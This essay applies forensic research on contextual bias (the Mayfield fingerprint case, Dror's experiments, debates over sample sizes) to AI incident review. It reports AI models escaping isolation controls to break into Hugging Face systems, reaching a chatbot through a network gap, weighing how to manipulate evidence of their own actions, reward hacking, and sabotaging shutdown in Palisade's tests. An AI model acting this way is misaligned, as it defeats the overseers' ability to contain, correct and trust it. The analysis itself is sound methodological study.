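# Contextual bias and sequential unmasking in forensic science as a model for AI incident review

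## What contextual bias is, and where it can enter an AI incident review

Contextual bias is a shift in an expert's judgement of evidence caused by information about the case rather than by the evidence. Psychologists and forensic scientists have studied it mostly in crime laboratories, where an examiner who compares fingerprints or DNA profiles may also learn that the suspect has confessed or that a colleague has declared a match. Some laboratories now control what an examiner learns and when. People who investigate the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a similar problem because they often begin with a theory of what went wrong. So far, the argument for adopting the laboratories' procedures in AI incident reviews rests mostly on analogy.

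### The Brandon Mayfield case

On March 11, 2004, terrorists set off bombs on commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people and injuring more than 1,400. The Spanish National Police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries, through Interpol, to help identify them. Eight days after the attack, the FBI Laboratory wrongly named Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of one print. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs the error in detail. The office interviewed about 70 people and consulted three fingerprint examiners from outside the FBI.

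The identification began when the FBI's automated system compared the Madrid print with millions of stored prints, looking for similar arrangements of the points where ridges end or split, and returned 20 candidates, including Mayfield. If the true source is in the database, his print should be among the candidates, but otherwise the system still returns a full list, made up of the closest non-matches among a huge number of people. Ouhnane Daoud, the Algerian national whom the Spanish police later identified as the source, was not in the database.

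An FBI examiner then compared the candidates with the Madrid print side by side. As many as ten points in Mayfield's print lay in much the same positions, and this likeness was real, since other FBI examiners later used the same ten points to identify Daoud. But the examiners went on to find more similarities. According to the Office of the Inspector General, they reasoned "backward" from features visible in Mayfield's known print to features in the Madrid print that were "not really there". They treated a murky patch in the Madrid print as a point of similarity because Mayfield's print had a clear feature in the corresponding place. They also relied on extremely small details, such as shapes they took for pores, none of which had a counterpart in Daoud's prints.

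Differences between the prints should have stopped the examiners from identifying Mayfield. Under the FBI's rule, a single difference without a valid explanation rules out an identification, and the entire upper left of the Madrid print did not correspond with Mayfield's. The examiners explained this as a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person. But the ridges flowed consistently across the gap, and the pressure was the same on both sides. The Office of the Inspector General found each explanation for the various differences plausible on its own, but there were too many of them taken together.

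A second examiner verified the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed. Later reviewers differed on whether that knowledge mattered. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened after the error called the verification "tainted". The Office of the Inspector General found no compelling evidence that the procedure had kept the verifier from disagreeing. It had little evidence to examine, because the verifier had retired, declined an interview, and had never had to write down the features or reasoning behind his conclusion. It also gave weight to the fact that an independent expert, whom a court appointed in May, reached the same wrong answer without any FBI colleague to defer to. But the court had asked the expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert also knew the FBI's answer in advance. The expert's error is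 evidence against loyalty to colleagues as the explanation, but expectation may still have contributed, as may the unusual similarity between the two men's prints.

On April 13 the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, without asking why the Spanish laboratory doubted the match, the FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI then sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the match, rather than giving the prints to an examiner who had no earlier conclusion to defend.

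By this time the examiners knew from the field investigation that Mayfield was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, and had contacts with suspected terrorists. The investigation had found nothing that tied him to the Madrid attacks. What the examiners learned about him cannot explain the original match, since they did not know his religion when they made it. But the Office of the Inspector General concluded that it contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the match in the following weeks, though it attributed that failure mainly to the similarity of the prints and to the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have revisited the match with more scepticism if it had been with someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine advertisements. The FBI arrested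 Mayfield on May 6. The Spanish police announced their identification of Daoud on May 19, the court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

### What separates contextual bias from other errors

Two kinds of information did harm in the Mayfield case. Mayfield's religion and his clients had no bearing on what the ridges looked like, and the examiners never needed to hear about them. They did need his fingerprint, to compare it with the print from Madrid. In forensic terms, the Madrid print was the trace evidence, which is material of unknown origin, and Mayfield's print was the reference material, the known item they compared it with. The reference material did harm because the examiners saw it before they had settled what the trace contained. In *Expert Decision Making*, Itiel Dror, a cognitive psychologist at University College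 London who has done much of the research on the subject, describes how both irrelevant information and the context in which experts receive information can distort their judgement.

Suppose that a hundred examiners judge the same pair of prints. Half of them first hear that the suspect has confessed, and the other half hear nothing about the case. If the first group declares a match more often than the second, by more than chance would produce, the confession caused the difference, and that difference is contextual bias. Disagreement among examiners within one group is inconsistency, which scatters judgements without pushing them in a particular direction. Incompetence would raise the number of errors in both groups. A biased examiner, unlike a dishonest one, believes the conclusion he reports. Experiments on working examiners use this design or close variants of it. They show what the same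 experts would have concluded without the context, which a single case cannot show.

Such a shift is an error even though it may make the examiner right more often. People who confess are more often guilty than people who do not, so leaning towards a match after hearing of a confession is a reasonable way to guess who left the print. But the court asked the examiner only how far the print itself supports the match, and it will hear about the confession separately. If the confession has already influenced the reading of the print, the court counts it twice and believes that it has two independent pieces of evidence. If the confession is false, both pieces are unreliable, and nothing in the examiner's report would warn anyone.

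Contextual bias arises from an ordinary part of perception, in which people fill in what they see with what they expect to find. A carelessly written figure reads as the letter B between an A and a C, and as the number 13 between a 12 and a 14. This usually helps, and reading would be painfully slow without it. Expectation contributes more when the signal is poor. It has much more influence on how an examiner reads a smudge that could be a ridge ending, a split or a speck of dirt than on how they read a crisp ridge ending. The errors in the Mayfield case follow that pattern. The ten points that first drew attention to him had a basis in the print, while the features that the examiners added afterwards came from its murkiest parts and smallest details.

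### Dror's eight sources, and why resolve is no protection

Information about the suspect is only one influence on an expert. In *Cognitive and Human Factors in Expert Decision Making*, Dror (2020) sorts eight sources of bias into three groups.

- **The case.** The sources are the data, the reference materials and the contextual information. Mayfield's known print, which led examiners to see its features in the Madrid print, is an example of reference material at work.
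- **The person.** This group takes in expectations from past cases (base rates), organisational factors, education and training, and personal factors. The FBI Laboratory's belief in the superiority of its own examiners, which made the Spanish result easy to dismiss, was an organisational factor.
- **Human nature.** The eighth source is the way human cognition works in everyone, including the habit of looking for more support once a conclusion seems right. An examiner who already has ten matching points and goes looking for an eleventh is doing this.

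The groups matter when designing a safeguard, because withholding facts about a case can directly affect only the first group. Training, employer and memories of recent cases can still influence an examiner who knows nothing about the suspect.

Dror also lists six common fallacies about bias. Two treat it as a failing of character, by holding that bias is an ethical issue and that it affects only "bad apples". Two others are that experts are impartial and immune, and that technology removes the problem. The remaining two are the blind spot, where people notice bias in others but miss it in themselves, and the illusion of control, the belief that experts who know about bias can overcome it by willpower. The last is probably the most tempting to a conscientious reviewer. Willpower fails because an expectation shapes what the expert sees before there is a judgement to correct. When a case file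 leads a fingerprint examiner to see a ridge ending in a smudge, he can't separate the file's influence from what is in the print. In discussing Dror's work, the American Bar Association quotes a passage making the same point, that people are typically unaware that a bias is affecting their judgement. An examiner who tries to compensate anyway can't know how much to adjust, and may overcorrect.

Experience does not solve this either. It sharpens skills, but it also builds strong expectations about what usually turns up, which is part of how experts work so fast. Three experienced FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all misread the Madrid print. The computer search was no safeguard, since it produced such a deceptive candidate.

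### What an AI incident review is

An AI incident review is an investigation, after harm or a near miss, of what an AI system did and why. Much of the work tends to fall to the developer's own staff, who hold the records and know how the system fits together. Outsiders sometimes join them, as they did after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated with the help of outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a separate account by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models,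 and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment from the company.

Reviewers of such an incident can use several kinds of record. Logs list commands, network requests and errors, and a transcript records a single run of the model from start to finish. Reviewers can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out as they work towards an answer. With the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, researchers can run the model again or study its inner workings. The training data and the rewards the model received in training may show where a habit came from. In the July case, OpenAI examined written reasoning, actions and final outputs from both training and testing, and quarantined the weights of the model most responsible.

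Reviewers' expectations can first affect an incident review when they choose what to examine, because there is so much material. A fingerprint examiner can look at the whole print, but Wijk and colleagues received over a thousand transcripts, and the message board the agents had used to coordinate held more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer). Nobody reads all of that closely, so reviewers sample it, search it and sort it with the help of other models, and these choices depend on what they think is worth finding. The passage quoted by the American Bar Association also covers this kind of bias, which can influence which analyses an expert decides to perform, and in what order. OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its automated monitors, so that they would catch a larger share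 of the behaviours already seen in the incident. This is a sensible way to measure how common a known problem was, but it is less useful for finding a cause that nobody has thought of.

Bias can also enter when a reviewer interprets an agent's written reasoning, which is often clipped and ambiguous. In its reasoning during one run from July, an agent raised the possibility of manipulating the evidence of its own actions and touched on whether its thoughts were logged. A reviewer who has just heard that the model deceives its overseers will take this as a plan to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues, who read many passages on the same theme, concluded that in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to trick the test's automated scorer, never humans. Whether an agent is trying to trick a scorer or people matters a good deal for what the developer should fix, and it is hard to determine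 from one line.

Reviewers also pick up theories from each other. OpenAI's staff answered questions from Wijk and colleagues while the company was still running its own inquiry, and the two groups developed their understanding in parallel. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, which limited one source of influence. But outside reviewers can hardly work without asking the people who built the system how it operates, and the answer can easily include an opinion about what went wrong.

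### The OpenAI pause of autumn 2026

Incidents of this kind now happen close together, so a reviewer usually knows about earlier ones before starting a review. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training was working on an information-search task. According to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, the model was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models.

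Anyone who opened the records of September 20 could already have known a great deal about OpenAI's recent incidents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes the attack on Hugging Face, a two-week pause in training that began in late July, new security measures in August, and dozens of further incidents that OpenAI had since acknowledged, some of them affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. In the same week, the research firm Transluce AI said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. A reviewer could also have had explanations in mind already, because in August OpenAI had traced the July incident to four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking (gaining a high score by unintended means), persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised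 communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published four days before the new incident, came with six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

In Dror's terms, some of this is contextual information and some of it is base rates, the sense of what the cause usually is. Organisational factors were also present. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS quotes the company as saying that the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it. An explanation centred on the gap therefore also offered the company a way to end the pause.

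None of this is evidence that OpenAI's investigation was biased, and somebody in the company needed most of the background information. A security engineer who did not know about July would have been worse at closing the gap. The risk applies to a narrower task, deciding from the transcript what the model was doing when it sent its queries to the chatbot. The published accounts already suggest different answers. Kahn wrote of a model that "broke out" of its testing environment, while the company's report described a gap in its controls. A reviewer with the first description in mind may read an unusual query as an attempt to get out, while a reviewer with the second in mind may read it as a routine attempt to find an answer, sent through an opening that should not have been there.

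## How much case context changes forensic experts' conclusions

Context has often affected judgements in studies of fingerprints, handwriting, hard drives, faces and other evidence. The size of the effect is harder to establish, because experts also change their minds when they are given no new information.

### Fingerprint examiners and their own past decisions

In the best-known experiment, Dror wanted to find out whether fingerprint examiners would stand by their earlier matches if they saw the same prints in a new context. David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain they would. He urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

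*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a test of five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed months earlier that researchers could test them during their normal work without telling them. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints in old case files that the examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner their old pair but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners could take as long as they liked and use their usual equipment, and they were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

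One examiner still saw a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and the fifth said there was too little information to decide.

The Madrid story was unusually strong context, as Dror and colleagues acknowledge, and it nearly gave the examiners the answer, since "no match" would have been correct if these had really been the Madrid prints. The experiment is good evidence that experienced people can fail to set aside a strong expectation even when asked to, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of milder information.

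Dror and colleagues argue that their result matters despite the small sample. Even if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the extra ones had changed a decision, roughly 10% of the group would still have proved susceptible, which they say would be serious enough in criminal cases. But this assumes that the Madrid story caused all four changes. Curley, Munro and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that the study had no control group. Some examiners might have changed their minds on a second look without hearing any story.

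### How often examiners change their minds anyway

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), a team from the FBI Laboratory and the research organisation Noblis, measured this ordinary inconsistency in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. Each examiner received 25 pairs of prints from the first test, with no case information and no hint that they had judged the pairs before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. On pairs they rated difficult, they repeated only about 70% of each. Most changes were to or from an inconclusive answer, and outright reversals were rare. The examiners changed nine of 265 correct matches to exclusions.

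A change rate of 10% is therefore about what examiners produce without any context, so the hypothetical about a larger sample is no longer persuasive. The actual result is much harder to attribute to ordinary inconsistency. If each of the five examiners had an 11% chance of abandoning a match on a second look, at least four would do so about once in 1,500 repetitions of the experiment. With the 31% chance that applies to difficult pairs, it would happen about once in 29. Three of the five also changed from a match to an exclusion, which examiners in the FBI study did about 3% of the time.

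Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, followed up with milder context and control trials. Six examiners each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, four they had called matches and four they had called exclusions. Half the pairs came with information of a kind that often reaches a laboratory, such as that the suspect had confessed, and half came with no context. Six of the 48 decisions changed. Two examiners changed no decisions, three changed one each, and one changed three.

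Slides published by the National Academies give enough detail to work out how the changes fell.

| Examiner's original rating of the pair | Changed with context | Changed without context |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Easy | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All pairs | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Writers report different percentages for this experiment because some count all 48 decisions, of which six changed (12.5%), and others count only the 24 made with context, of which four changed (17%). *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports the second figure as the share of earlier judgements that examiners changed after hearing of a confession or an alibi. The figure is correct, but the same examiners changed 8% of their judgements when given no context, so 17% overstates the effect of context by about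 a factor of two.

Even the remaining difference of eight percentage points could be due to chance. If context had no effect and the six changes fell at random across the 48 trials, four or more would land in the context half about one time in three. A standard calculation puts the true effect between 10 points fewer changes with context and 27 points more. On the difficult pairs, the two conditions differ by only one changed decision, and examiners in the FBI study changed about 30% of their difficult decisions without any context. The change on an easy pair is more suggestive, because the examiner went from a match to an exclusion after receiving information that pointed to exclusion.

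*Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts* (Dror and Rosenthal, 2008) reanalysed these experts' decisions, without adding new trials, and put their consistency at 89%, almost exactly the FBI figure. The 2006 fingerprint experiments therefore show a large effect from an extreme story, but the effect of everyday case information may be modest or absent.

### Handwriting, hair and DNA

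A 1984 handwriting experiment by Larry Miller found a sharper difference between groups. Miller gave twelve people three forged cheques. Six of them also received a handwriting sample from one suspect and potentially biasing information about the case. The other six received samples from three suspects and no case information. Four of the six with case information wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques, one was undecided, and one correctly eliminated him. All six in the other group correctly eliminated all three suspects.

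A split that lopsided would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if the groups did not really differ. But Miller gave the first group the story and a single suspect, and the second group no story and three suspects, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the story. Having only one suspect can create an expectation by itself, since an examiner may assume the police had a reason to send that person's handwriting.

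Miller's later experiment on human hair suggests that this second influence is powerful. He gave 14 examiners four comparisons each. Half of the comparisons were between the crime-scene hair and one suspect's hair, and the other half were between the crime-scene hair and hairs from five suspects. None of the suspects' hairs came from the same person as the crime-scene hair. According to the National Academies slides, false matches made up 30.4% of the responses with one suspect and 3.8% with five.

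The most quoted study of bias in DNA analysis also concerns a real case. After a gang rape, one of the men involved testified against another in return for a lower sentence. The laboratory knew about the testimony and concluded that it could not exclude the accused man as a contributor to a mixture of several people's DNA. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian gave the same material to 17 other analysts without telling them about the testimony. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the laboratory.

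Sixteen of the 17 analysts may have disagreed with the original conclusion because the testimony had biased it, or because it was a minority answer that one analyst in 17 gives even without context. Dror and Hampikian did not give the testimony to a second group of analysts, so their only example of a judgement made with context is the original one, which came from another laboratory some time before. Analysts also disagree about DNA mixtures when they have no context to mislead them. The 17 analysts gave three different answers. In two American studies, 69 and then 108 laboratories interpreted mixtures from mock cases, and their answers varied considerably, as Curley and colleagues note in their review.

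### Searching a hard drive, a crime scene or a workplace

AI incident reviewers have to search for their evidence before they can interpret it, so a study of investigators who do the same is more useful to them than another fingerprint study, even if its results are less clear-cut.

The closest match is an experiment that Nina Sunde, of the Norwegian Police University College, published with Dror in 2021. Digital forensic examiners recover and interpret evidence from computers and phones, and Sunde and Dror recruited 53 of them in eight countries. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that the examiners were not very consistent with one another and that contextual information biased what they observed. Berney-Edwards writes in *Are Digital Forensics Experts prone to bias?* that the participants found more or less evidence on the hard drives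 depending on what they knew about the case.

The design follows the scheme in Dror's (2016) *A Hierarchy of Expert Performance*, which separates experts' reliability (consistency) from their biasability (susceptibility to irrelevant information). Researchers can test either one by comparing an expert with himself or with other experts, on observations (what the expert notices) or on conclusions, which makes eight combinations. Most of the fingerprint experiments tested only conclusions. Sunde and Dror's result concerns observations, which come earlier in the work and are harder to check afterwards. A colleague can re-examine a pair of fingerprints that an examiner misjudged, but a colleague reading a report has no reason to look for a file that the examiner never opened and the report doesn't mention.

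The low consistency is as important as the bias. According to The Justice Gap, Sunde and Dror took it to show a "serious and urgent need for quality assurance" in digital forensics. It also makes the effect of context harder to measure, because the sample of 53 was split into small groups whose averages would have differed somewhat even if everyone had received the same story. The experiment supports the claim that context can influence a search, but a count of traces on one hard drive does not provide an error rate for reading an AI agent's transcripts.

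Crime scene investigators also search for evidence. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2019 experiment in which van den Eeden, de Poot and van Koppen sent experienced investigators and undergraduates to a mock crime scene. Biasing information influenced both groups to the same degree, affecting both their behaviour at the scene and their impressions of it. This matters for incident review because an investigator's first actions can determine what evidence is available to interpret later. In the same year as the digital study, MacLean and Dror studied the reliability and biasability of workplace safety inspectors, and reported that contextual information affected their professional judgement too. Safety inspectors are a useful comparison because they look for hazards and causes rather than matching prints to a suspect.

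### Faces, and the effect of a machine's confidence

Two 2025 experiments on face recognition used members of the public, which allowed larger samples but limits what the results can show about experts.

Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to play the part of examiners using facial recognition software. Each participant saw a surveillance camera picture of a robber and three candidates the software had supposedly found. In one task, the candidates were randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with the top score as most similar to the robber (4.2 on average), followed by those with the middle score (3.6) and the lowest (3.2). However, the scores had no effect on whom participants accused. The 110 who picked a culprit divided almost equally among the three candidates.

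The other task replaced the scores with random facts about the candidates' lives. One man had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 participants who picked a culprit, 51% chose the man who had committed similar crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison, and 23% the Coast Guard veteran. In this task, the similarity ratings moved less than the accusations, and the overall effect on ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

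The experiment cannot show that a story about a person biases judgments more than a number from a machine, because the faces in the first task were all White, those in the second were all Black, and most participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to tell apart, and Stewart and Kukucka suggest that this added difficulty may have allowed more bias. Participants also paid poor attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a short check of what they had read, and the researchers kept the rest in the analysis.

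Better evidence on the effect of machine output comes from professionals. Dror and three colleagues (2012) ran searches on an automated fingerprint system and shuffled the list of candidates before giving it to examiners. Stewart and Kukucka report that examiners spent more time on whichever print was listed first and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. Reviewers who read an AI system's transcripts in an automated monitor's ranked order work from a similar kind of list.

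Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, provide the clearest measurement of how much context changes judgements, because they compared helpful context, misleading context and no context. Their 195 participants each watched 36 short videos of a man in a corridor and then judged whether a photograph showed the same man. Before some of the photographs, participants read that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had declared a match or a non-match. These verdicts were right half the time.

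When the photograph showed a different man, participants got 5.0 trials out of six right after a correct verdict, 4.7 after no verdict and 4.5 after a wrong one. When it showed the same man, the scores were 5.0, 4.9 and 4.5. In both cases, participants scored about eight percentage points higher after a correct verdict than after a wrong one. They were still right in three trials out of four after a wrong verdict, so most evidently relied on their own judgment most of the time.

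Curley and colleagues also report that people with a better memory for faces were no less susceptible. Only one of the 195 people tested reached the level of a super-recogniser, so this finding applies to ordinary differences in face memory among the public.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Some experiments have tested for contextual bias and found none. Schiffer and Champod (2007) asked 48 forensic science students to analyse fingermarks, and varied both the case information and whether the students could see a known print. Neither affected the students' analyses, so they did not reason backward from the known print as the examiners in the Mayfield case had.

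Other null results come from professionals. Hall and Player (2008) gave fingerprint experts from London's Metropolitan Police a poor-quality mark that supposedly came from either a murder or a forgery, and the seriousness of the crime did not alter their conclusions. In 1989 Beckham and two colleagues asked 180 mental health experts to assess defendants who pleaded insanity, and found no statistically significant bias. Kerstholt and colleagues found no effect of context on judgements of shoe prints, or in a first study of whether a particular gun had fired a bullet. They then compared the first and second examiners' conclusions in real firearms cases, expecting more bias from the first, who usually knew more about the case. Instead, the second examiner was more likely to conclude that the gun had fired the bullet.

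Langenburg, Bochet and Ford (2014) also used real cases, compiling statistics from fingerprint casework, and saw less cause for concern than the experimenters had. But laboratories do not assign cases to examiners at random, and cases that arrive with a lot of context may differ from the others in many ways. Critics replied that the scoring looked subjective and that the categories did not capture the analyst's expectations, the analyst's hopes or the ambiguity of the evidence, which are the factors that should produce bias. They took the same records as a sign that examiners do use context to help them decide.

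The ambiguity of the material may explain why some experiments found an effect of context and others did not. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which context influenced judgements of difficult fingerprints more than easier ones, distorted bite marks more than pristine ones, and inconclusive lie-detector charts more than conclusive ones. Dror and Charlton found much the same with students before they tested experts. An experiment that uses clear material may therefore find no effect, even if the same context would bias a harder judgement. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but Hall and Player found no significant effect although they chose a poor mark, and Curley and colleagues found that grainy video made people less accurate without making them significantly more susceptible to the super-recogniser's verdict.

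Another possible explanation is that many of the studies were too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose context doubles the rate of changed decisions from 8% to 17%, as Dror and Charlton's figures suggest. A study would need about 240 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Dror and Charlton had 24. A study of similar size provides very little evidence, whether its result is null or positive.

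### The dispute over the evidence

Practising examiners began to raise these weaknesses in 2009, after Krane, Ford and colleagues, a group of scientists and lawyers, proposed in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008) that laboratories withhold case information from DNA analysts. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed that bias was a danger but objected that nobody knew how often it occurred. He added that if laboratories adopted the proposal, nobody would be able to tell whether it had helped. Krane, Ford and colleagues agreed that the field needed more research, but thought it unreasonable to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to an influence that psychologists had found almost everywhere else.

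Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, then reviewed the studies they had cited. He found that several had tested students, one was a reanalysis of earlier data, and the few that tested real examiners had mixed results. He accepted that Dror's two experiments gave some support for bias. But in the second experiment, five of the six changed decisions moved away from a match and only one moved towards it. That looked to him like a tendency to back away from declaring a match under pressure, which is a different problem from convicting innocent people.

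Krane and colleagues answered part of this with new facts. Miller's twelve "college students" of 1984 were part-time students, and four of them were document examiners who worked for police agencies and had qualified to testify in court. The other eight had completed their training. In the group given case information, one qualified examiner wrongly identified the suspect, the other was undecided, and only a trainee reached the correct conclusion. Krane and colleagues suggest that experience may make examiners more susceptible to the influence of case information, but results from three people are weak evidence for that.

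In their answer about direction, they reasonably argue that a false exclusion is also an error, and that context in real casework usually points towards guilt because police tend to submit evidence they think is incriminating. But they go too far in treating the single change from an exclusion to a match as a false positive rate of at least 1 in 48. The prints came from real cases in which nobody knew the true answer for certain, so the examiner may have been correcting an earlier mistake.

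It is unclear whether students can stand in for experts in these studies. At the mock crime scene, context influenced professionals and students equally. But Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) found that it influenced novices more than fingerprint experts, and that novices made 46 errors while experts made four. Experience may protect people mainly in tasks where they learn whether they were right. If so, it would do little to protect incident reviewers, who often never learn whether their conclusions were correct.

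In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko published a systematic review of 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. They concluded that the studies demonstrated the influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Two newer reviews, by Neal and colleagues (2022) and Buongiorno and colleagues (2025), cover forensic mental health and psychiatry, where experts assess people and rarely compare physical or digital traces.

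In a 2020 editorial, Curley and two colleagues drew a gloomier lesson from the 29 studies that Cooper and Meterko reviewed, criticising small samples, poor reporting and participants who might have guessed the purpose of the research. Kukucka (2020), who has run several experiments on bias, replied in *People who live in ivory towers shouldn't throw stones* that they had misrepresented the review. Kukucka pointed out that Cooper and Meterko had found a critical failure of blinding in only one study, and that in many of the others each examiner served as his or her own control, so differences between groups could not explain the results. Curley and colleagues had also described the participants in one of Kukucka's studies as psychology undergraduates when they were adults from the general population. Curley, Munro and Lages (2020) apologised for this in their *Author response*, but noted that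 Cooper and Meterko had found many of the other studies short of ideal, and that none of the 29 had reported its randomisation procedure.

The critics have the better case on sample size. Practising examiners took part in 21 of the 29 studies, with an average of about 37 per study, and 13 of the 21 had fewer than 25 examiners. Kukucka replied that samples had been growing by about seven people a year since 2006. Curley and his co-authors found that this growth was no longer statistically significant without one recent study of 192 participants. Small studies can miss real effects. If journals are also more willing to publish small studies that find an effect than small studies that don't, the published effects will be too large on average.

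The two sides also disagreed about whether bias does any harm when it leads to the right answer. In a 2017 experiment by Stevenage and Bennett, fingerprint examiners saw the result of a DNA test before they compared two prints. They became more accurate when the DNA result was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Curley and colleagues took this as a sign that context can help. Kukucka objected that this would count the DNA evidence twice, and noted that someone with no training could get a fairly good score by copying the DNA result. Curley and colleagues replied that they did not endorse using irrelevant information, and that researchers should measure how strong bias is instead of collecting more demonstrations of it. Five years later, Curley's own experiment with faces measured the strength of bias and found an effect.

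### What size of effect the evidence supports

For everyday context, such as a confession or another person's verdict, the two most useful comparisons both give a difference of about eight percentage points. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, this is the difference between how often examiners changed their decisions with context and without it. In the experiment with faces, it is the difference in accuracy between people who had read a correct verdict and people who had read a wrong one. The two figures measure different things, so their agreement is partly a coincidence. The first is so uncertain that it is compatible with no effect. The second is much more certain, but the participants were members of the public. For planning, a reviewer could reasonably assume that ordinary context will alter up to about one in ten close judgements.

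The effect can be far larger when the context strongly suggests the answer, as when four of five examiners changed their conclusions after being told the Madrid story. It is probably small when the evidence is clear. Searches through large amounts of material are the closest parallel to an AI incident review. There is good reason to expect context to affect these searches, but there is no estimate of the effect's size that a reviewer could safely use.

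Experts' ordinary inconsistency is at least as large as any effect of everyday context that researchers have measured in them. An organisation that hid the case context from every examiner, but had only one examiner judge each item, would remove the bias but not the inconsistency. Based on the FBI study's figures, about three in ten of its examiners' matches and exclusions on difficult comparisons would change if the same examiners repeated those comparisons seven months later.

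## Whether people and AI systems investigating models are biased in the same way

There is little direct evidence about bias in people who investigate AI failures, and most of it comes from disputes and post-mortems, which lack a comparison group. AI systems that judge other AI systems are easier to test, because a researcher can run the same judge on the same record with and without a misleading remark. In experiments published in 2026 that did this, the misleading remarks changed a noticeable share of the judges' correct verdicts.

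### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best-documented dispute concerns models that prevented their own shutdown. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported the experiment in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). It gave each model simple maths problems to work on and, partway through, told it that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes prevented it, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test.

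Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allows the shutdown cannot finish the problems. Palisade then tried four clearer wordings, the strongest putting the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Resistance became less frequent but did not stop. Codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Palisade also tested for a survival drive, with mixed results. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" in the shutdown instruction reduced resistance only in o3. Warning the models that they would never run again increased resistance in every model tested, though Palisade thought the models had probably recognised that scenario as fiction.

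In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda re-examined the behaviour. They read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after the shutdown notice and found that, whenever it failed to comply, the reasoning was about how to finish the task or save its work. They then tested this explanation by changing the instructions and running each version 1,000 times.

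| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions.

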